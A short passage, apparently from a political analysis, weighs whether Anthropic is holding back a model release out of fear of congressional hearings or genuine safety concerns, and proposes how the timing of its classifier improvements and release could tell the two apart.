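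Fear of Congress is therefore a better political explanation than the election, but it is hard to separate from concern about safety because the incidents that would interest Congress were real. Anthropic's review in January may help distinguish the two. If the company improves its classifiers and releases the model before the hearings, it probably wasn't waiting for Congress. Politics would be much harder to rule out if the classifiers are ready and the company still doesn't release the model until after the hearings.
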